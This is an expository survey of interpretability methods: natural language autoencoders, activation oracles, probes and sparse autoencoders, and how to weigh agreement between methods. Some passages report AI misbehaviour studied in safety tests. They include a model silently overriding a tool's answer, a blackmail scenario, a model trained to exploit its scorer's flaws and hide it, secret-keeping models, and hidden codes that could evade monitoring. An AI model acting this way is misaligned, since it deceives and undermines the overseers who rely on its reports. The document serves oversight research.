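A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages, z. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its final activation into a reconstruction ĥ. Both are trained to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the reconstructor by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward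 for a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text z affects this score only through ĥ, so two texts that lead to the same ĥ score equally well, even if one is true and the other is false or unreadable. Two additions keep the text readable. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This step alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and without it, some runs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from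 the style of the summaries.

### Explanations that other methods supported

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. The graph confirms that the model had a cached answer, but corrects the NLA's description by showing that the model drew on both numbers and relied more on its own. The NLA also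 mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, but features for the endings of numbers don't show whether that interpretation is right.

A second check used an intervention. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA mentioned a rabbit at the line break between them. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it at the line break:

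h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain the partial success in Opus 4.6.

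The most independent confirmation came from training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the reply, often before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

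### False statements about the input

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

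*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false claims increased during ordinary NLA training on smaller open models. They increased less when the reconstructor predicted the whole range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims after changes to the method, but reports that long training can lower performance on some auditing tests.

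*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows why the objective does so little to make details accurate. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced one at a time with a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive: in a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, it succeeded only 28% of the time. A rough correction for this raises the figure to only about 7%. The reconstructions held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but got much worse when the content words were masked, so they depend on the gist of the description.

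The extreme case comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which trained two NLAs on the same 7-billion-weight model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods:

| Starting summaries | FVE before main training | FVE at the end | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
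| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, although over 99% of its claims were false. This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained on only the final passage of each summary, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. In these small NLAs, much of the remaining text apparently contributes little to the reconstruction. The Claude NLA was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs.

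Training does remove some useless content. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same in every summary, it took up space without helping to tell one activation from another. Training creates less pressure to remove a false detail that varies with the activation, since that detail can help tell activations apart.

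### Do explanations contain more than the input text?

Even an accurate description may only repeat what a person could learn by reading the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. An early kind of oracle that read Llama 3's activations was right 64% of the time on average, and Llama 3 did equally well when given just the text and the question.

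Equal scores on this test leave open whether the oracle used the activations. The researchers then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well for most kinds of fact. When they arranged for the explainer and the target model to have different knowledge, the explainer's answers often reflected its own.

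A better test keeps the text fixed and changes the model's internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) did this with pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with information missing. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both. In 53 cases the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions, and it never identified what was missing. This is consistent with an oracle that recovers nearby words and guesses from them. But the researchers did not report a probe on the same activations, so the difference may not have been readable at those tokens.

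The oracle did poorly on other safety-relevant tasks too. About half its answers were too vague to check. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12. When the task was to detect whether the model had changed its answer to please the user, the oracle's AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe. The probe's score is inflated because the researchers measured it on the probe's own training data.

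However, some results cannot come from the text. The same report describes an oracle that detected a slight steering towards pirate talk before the model's output visibly changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran models with secret words and their original versions on the same prompts. They subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to an NLA trained only on the original model. The NLA named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, and the NLA could only have learned the word from the activations. This is strong evidence that NLAs can read more than the input, although they did worse than the best specialised methods at detecting models fine-tuned on harmful advice.

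Reading such information may not require a trained explainer. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model a searchable database of 26 million activations with their surrounding texts, plus simple tools for building probes. Without any training, this system outperformed an oracle and an SAE at finding concepts and extracting secrets. It also returned the directions it used, which other researchers can test.

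### Blind spots

An explainer can also miss information that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a secret word. One might expect an oracle trained on a particular model to read that model best. The opposite happened:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
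|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game. That may be why the figures are so much higher than the 21% in the first test, where 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. For models trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

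Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Probes on the secret-keeping models were also nearly perfect, but Bersia and Gaintseva caution that these may have recognised each fine-tuned model rather than its word. The result in the first row of the table avoids this problem, because an oracle trained on the original model named the word from the same kind of activations, so the information was there. Ablating some of the failing oracles' learned weights traced the failure to their middle and late layers, where the oracle turns that information into an answer.

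NLAs can miss things too. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned such suspicions less often. This was partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined only 50 random tokens in each long transcript. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right next to where the model wrote it.

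### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these problems follow from what reconstruction measures. They imagine an NLA description with two parts. The first part, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", identifies the activation. The second, that the model is choosing to break bad news gently, describes what the activation does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part, deleting the second doesn't increase the reconstruction error. Replacing the second with a false account, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, increases the error only to the extent that the new words move ĥ. Reconstruction therefore shows that a description is enough to identify a state, but not that it faithfully describes the state's role.

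Evidence from an early NLA fits this distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak link between reconstruction and truth. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor is responding to how closely a claim relates to the text, since a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. This argument is inconclusive because a measure of partial truth would produce the same order. The NLA trained on falsehoods is better evidence for their conclusion.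 But all these experiments test claims about the input text, not claims about what an activation does.

The steering experiments provide better evidence. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme, so the words are connected to something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They are right, but the intervention also has a weakness. Adding a vector for "mouse" might produce a mouse even if the model had made no plan, just as editing a layer that never held the fact can make a model say "Paris". A useful control would be to add the same vector at tokens where the NLA describes no rhyme. If it worked equally well there, its success at the line break would be weak evidence of planning.

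Another edit is less open to this objection because it did not name the desired output. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code earlier in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. As Šekrst and Geld say, the state could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers. Further interventions could distinguish these possibilities. For example, a representation of rewards, unlike a tendency towards even numbers, should also affect other choices that depend on the reward. The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

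The developers advise users to read for recurring themes and to confirm important findings by other means. Reading for recurring themes improves accuracy, because claims about themes are right more often than claims about details, and claims that recur across tokens are more likely to be true. However, the theme is also the easiest thing to learn from reading the passage itself, so these more reliable claims are often less informative about the model.

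Šekrst and Geld object that confirmation is missing where people most need it, as with hidden goals or a model's unstated belief that it is being tested. The NLA's measure of this belief rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But a state that tracked only the artificial style of a prompt might have responded in the same way.

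This objection is partly right. Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, but researchers can intervene on a model without knowing its goals. Šekrst and Geld propose using ablation or steering to test a sample of the claims about what states do, which they say should take little work once the NLA has located the state. They also suggest listing these claims separately from claims that identify a state, and publishing the error rate for claims that people can check against the text. These seem like sensible additions to the developers' advice, although the error rate for claims about the text may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

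### Copies as witnesses

A learned explainer can be more accurate when it is a copy of the target model. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from a different developer, to read Llama 3's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of fact. Llama 3 scored between 41% and 84% when reading its own activations.

An explainer that is a copy of its target can answer from its own knowledge instead of reading the target's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested an oracle on topics that its target, a Chinese model, avoids discussing, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed the censored facts more readily when it received no activations, so its correct answers were not evidence that it had read those facts from the target.

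An explainer trained from a copy of the target model may also share the target's reluctance or omissions. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe ...* trained oracles from models that already had an unusual behaviour, and the oracles rarely identified it. Training the oracle from an earlier version of the model can help, as in the secret-word experiments. But some behaviours develop during the first stage of training, so there may be no earlier version without them.

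Starting as a copy of the model doesn't always give an explainer a blind spot. In one auditing exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The NLA, which started as a copy of this model, helped an automated auditor discover the cause of the behaviour. An SAE found features for individual flaws but not for the general idea. The NLA could have supplied that idea from memory, because its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. However, NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual flaws but not the general idea, and memory alone would not obviously produce that difference between layers.

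The verbalizer and reconstructor in an NLA can also develop a private code. Dingeto found such codes in artificial data whose content he knew exactly. The verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret, while an independently trained reconstructor could use the true statements but mostly not the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, because paraphrasing or translating the descriptions barely lowered the FVE. That test rules out codes that depend on phrasing, but it would miss codes made of false statements, which a good paraphrase preserves.

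### When an explainer and a probe disagree

Suppose an explainer's output describes a model as suspecting a test, but a probe for that suspicion finds nothing. The first step is to give the same text and question to a copy of the model that does not receive the activations. If the copy gives the same answer, the explainer's output adds no evidence about the internal state. If the disagreement is over a specific detail, the explainer most likely made it up. In the Qwen NLA that Dingeto audited, probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, which suggests that many of the stated details were not in the activation.

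But the probe may be at fault. A linear probe can fail because its labels don't match the model's variables, as happened with Othello-GPT, and an explainer could suggest better labels. Researchers can then train a new probe on those labels, or try a nonlinear probe, and test it on new examples. If the new probe succeeds, the explainer has led to a real discovery, although an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses the information.

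A probe can also find a concept that the explainer doesn't mention. The omission is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because an NLA has room for only a few passages and an oracle may have learned not to report the concept. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, probes could recover some facts 55–72% of the time, while the NLA stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers carry no sign of certainty, so a denial gives no indication of how much weight it deserves. If the probe works on new data where the concept and its usual correlates don't occur together, the better conclusion is that the activation contains the information and the explainer missed it. Finding out whether the model acts on that information requires an intervention.

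## How much weight agreement and disagreement deserve

When a probe confirms a learned explainer's description, the agreement is reassuring, but it may arise because both methods rely on the same misleading cue. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a complicated computation or from ordinary errors in either method. The weight that agreement or disagreement deserves depends on how often each method is wrong and how often both are wrong together.

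### Why independence matters

Scientists have long checked results by obtaining them in more than one way, and philosophers call a result robust if it holds up under such checks. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, opens with the biologist Richard Levins's motto, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and describes the practice as using several means to "triangulate" on a phenomenon. His "overdetermination" means determining one thing in several ways, not the redundant pathways of earlier sections.

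Agreement between methods deserves more weight when the methods are independent. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can trust a structure seen through different kinds of microscope because the instruments rely on unrelated physical processes. Stegenga and Menon explain that the independence condition should ensure that agreement comes from the object under study, not from a flaw the methods share. They add that many philosophers have taken independence to mean that the methods rest on different materials or theories. That is a useful rule of thumb, but two methods with different designs can still fail on the same cases.

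Some critics think the condition is too hard to meet. In their review of the debate about scientific models, Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report that some philosophers think robustness never provides real evidence, while others accept it as evidence under strict conditions. The objection may be weaker for measurements than for models. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* distinguishes between deriving one result from several models and detecting one thing in several ways. Interpretability methods mostly detect one thing in several ways.

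Schupbach finds the usual formal definitions of diverse evidence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. Harris (2025) examines this proposal in *Robustness Reexamined*. A simple rule based on this idea is that a second method adds evidence if it could have ruled out a rival explanation of the first result. Suppose a probe seems to detect truth but may only detect likely text. A second probe trained on the same sentences could make the same mistake, but a test on true but unlikely sentences and false but likely ones could expose it.

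In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for shared errors in the data. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. If anxiety scores from a questionnaire and from an observer correlate at 0.3, but questionnaire scores for anxiety and sociability correlate at 0.6, the questionnaire scores probably reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Interpretability researchers could run the same check with probes and dictionary features for truth and sentiment, using sentences in which the two concepts vary separately. Campbell and Fiske regarded independence between methods as a matter of degree.

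### What interpretability methods share

Two methods have independent errors if learning that one is wrong about a case doesn't make it more likely that the other is wrong too. Interpretability methods often fall short of this because they share:

- Data: probes and dictionaries trained on the same texts can learn the same coincidences.
- Gradients: many attribution and circuit-finding methods use them, and they can mislead wherever the output levels off.
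- Linearity: linear probes, SAEs and steering all treat a concept as a direction.
- Dictionaries: two analyses built on one SAE both miss whatever it fails to capture.
- Labelling models: the same language model may write a feature's description and then grade it.

Adding methods doesn't help if they all miss the same thing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all suggest they are identical, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

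Something similar may have happened in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched language models for a variable that records whether an addition carries a one. In Gemma 2 2B, five methods averaged between 29% and 33%, about the level of chance. The model may have no such variable, or the methods may have missed it. Four of them look only for single entries or directions, and the fifth swaps the whole activation, which changes everything else the activation encodes. The researchers point out that the model could also store the carry in a nonlinear form.

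### How much agreement adds

Suppose two methods answer yes-or-no questions about a model, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and they disagree in the other 32%. When they agree, they are therefore right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. A shared flaw that made them wrong together more often would lower that figure, even if each method were still right 80% of the time.

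Now suppose a common flaw makes both wrong in 10% of cases. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in 8/9 of the remaining cases, where errors are still independent:

| | Independent errors | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 11% |
| Disagree | 32% | 18% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% |

The methods with the common flaw disagree less, but their agreement is weaker evidence. For any two methods with the same accuracy p that disagree in a fraction d of cases,

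accuracy when they agree = (p − d/2) / (1 − d).

If two methods never disagree, an answer they share is no more likely to be correct than an answer from either method alone. A fall in disagreement may therefore mean that the methods have become more accurate, or only that their errors have become more alike.

Agreement between two methods is more convincing when there are many possible answers, because methods that err independently rarely choose the same wrong one. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If their common flaw leads both to the same wrong answer, this falls to about 88%.

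Shared errors also limit what researchers gain by averaging methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one team averaged four sets of circuit scores. Three sets came from variants of one gradient-based method, and the fourth came from a method that started with the scores of one of those variants. In three tests, the average beat the best of the four by only 3–10% on a measure of how much of a behaviour the circuits recover. Averaging methods with less in common might have helped more.

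### Disagreement as evidence of complexity

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a computation is equally likely to be simple or complex, and that two methods disagree about 60% of complex computations and 32% of simple ones. If they disagree, the probability that the computation is complex is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.32) = 65%.

The 32% disagreement rate assumes that the two methods are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. If they instead disagree about 55% of simple computations, the probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.55) = 52%, so their disagreement provides almost no evidence.

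Three disagreements between separate pairs of methods, all with independent errors, would raise the probability to 87% if methods disagree on 32% of simple computations, but only to 56% if they disagree on 55% of them.

Researchers therefore have to measure how often the methods disagree about simple computations as well as complex ones. The rate for simple ones may be high. When Krishna and colleagues compared feature attribution methods, some disagreed about as much on logistic regression as on neural networks.

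### Repeated runs

The easiest control is to rerun one method with a different seed or data sample. Two SAEs trained with different seeds can share fewer than half their features, so a mismatch between one SAE and another method may not reveal anything about the model.

Another team in the competition used repeated samples to improve its circuits. Its starting method gives each connection a positive score if it helps the model do the task and a negative score if it hinders. The team removed connections whose scores changed sign from one sample to another, and also changed how it selected connections from the scores. In most tests, its circuits matched the full models about as closely as the best earlier ones. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the mismatch was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method, where 0 is a perfect match. Removing connections with unstable scores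 evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

Repeated runs also can't detect a constant error. A method that always mistakes likely text for true text will do so with every seed.

### Randomised networks

One way to check for constant errors is to apply the whole method to a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image attribution methods in 2018, and some failed.

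Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared the trained models with three randomised versions:

- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
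- the model as it was before training.

In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so the input for a word was different every time it appeared. For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words had activated the feature.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, descriptions from the randomised networks scored lower than those from the trained ones.

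The descriptions can still be accurate, because a random network produces different activations for different words, and an SAE can find a feature that responds to "trainers" or "papers". But a high score is not evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from randomised ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. They tested only one family of models, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

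*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed that advantage.

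What a randomisation test shows depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In an experiment on the locations of places, researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than 38%. The test therefore showed that training had affected the later layers, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

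Researchers can also randomise part of the method instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept the dictionary directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on tests of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), single features as classifiers (0.69 against 0.72) and fact editing (0.73 against 0.72).

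These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because the directions were not very random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. That is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the SAE could learn a great deal.

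With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fixed directions therefore achieved at most about half of the ordinary SAEs' improvement over doing nothing. Single features worked equally well as classifiers with fixed and learned directions, scoring 0.70 at one setting. The classification test therefore doesn't seem able to show whether an SAE has learned good directions, while the reconstruction and editing tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones.

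Randomised networks show how often a method finds something in a network that has learned nothing. But they can't show how often methods disagree about simple computations, because a random network computes a complicated function, even though that function has no purpose. Measuring that rate requires networks with simple mechanisms that researchers already know.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

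Ordinary training rarely produces a network whose mechanism is beyond dispute, as the arguments over modular addition showed. Researchers can instead build a known mechanism into a network. A tool called Tracr converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike in any normally trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used training to plant circuits in 86 small transformers. Each network had to meet three requirements:

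1. It gives the right answers.
2. If one part of the planted circuit receives its activation from another input, the output changes as it would in the original program.
3. If a part outside the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

When they left out the third requirement, parts outside the circuit still affected the output.

Five circuit-finding methods were compared on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, could not establish which of the two was better. A gradient-based method that averages over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

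MIB also includes a planted circuit, in a small model that does the name task described earlier (indirect object identification). The benchmark tests the same methods on the same task in ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. There it measures how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour:

| Method | Planted circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: mismatch (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: mismatch (lower is better) |
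|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient estimate, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Here the AUC compares connections in the circuit with those outside it. Patching each connection directly should be the most accurate way to measure its effect, since the gradient methods only estimate that effect. Direct patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Patching is slow, so they used fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several.

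### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Gupta and colleagues present some evidence that planted networks resemble normally trained ones. In one comparison, the weights of a planted network were distributed very similarly to those of a normally trained network, unlike the weights from Tracr. When the researchers removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, the accuracy of planted networks also followed that of normally trained ones more closely than the accuracy of Tracr networks did.

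Unlike ordinary models, the planted networks are very small, and each does only one task. Their gradients are also tiny, possibly because training continued until the networks met the requirements perfectly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these tiny gradients may explain why two gradient-based methods did badly. If so, those methods share a flaw that may matter less in ordinary models, and their agreement on a planted network would be misleading. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero also changed the output of some networks, so the planted circuits may not be the whole mechanism.

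The training requirements also exclude much of the complexity that researchers suspect in natural networks. A network would fail the second requirement if a backup pathway outside the circuit restored the original answer after an intervention. Planted networks should therefore have little of the redundancy that makes ablations hard to interpret in language models. So they are suitable for measuring how often methods disagree about simple mechanisms, but a method that does well on them may do badly on redundant mechanisms.

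The MIB results also suggest caution. The gradient estimate with average activations was nearly the best on the planted circuit but far from it on GPT-2, although the task was the same. The comparison is imperfect because the planted-circuit score measures whether a method finds the right connections, while the GPT-2 score measures whether its circuits reproduce behaviour, which several different circuits may do equally well.

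Planted features raise a similar problem, because a small change in the planted data can turn near-perfect recovery into failure. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The planted directions were also active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

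A benchmark would be more useful for interpreting disagreement if it varied the planted complexity. Researchers could train one set of networks with a single pathway and another with two sufficient pathways, keep the task and size the same, and measure how often each pair of methods disagrees in each set. This would provide both rates in the calculation above. MIB and InterpBench report how well each method performs, but not how often two methods make the same mistake.
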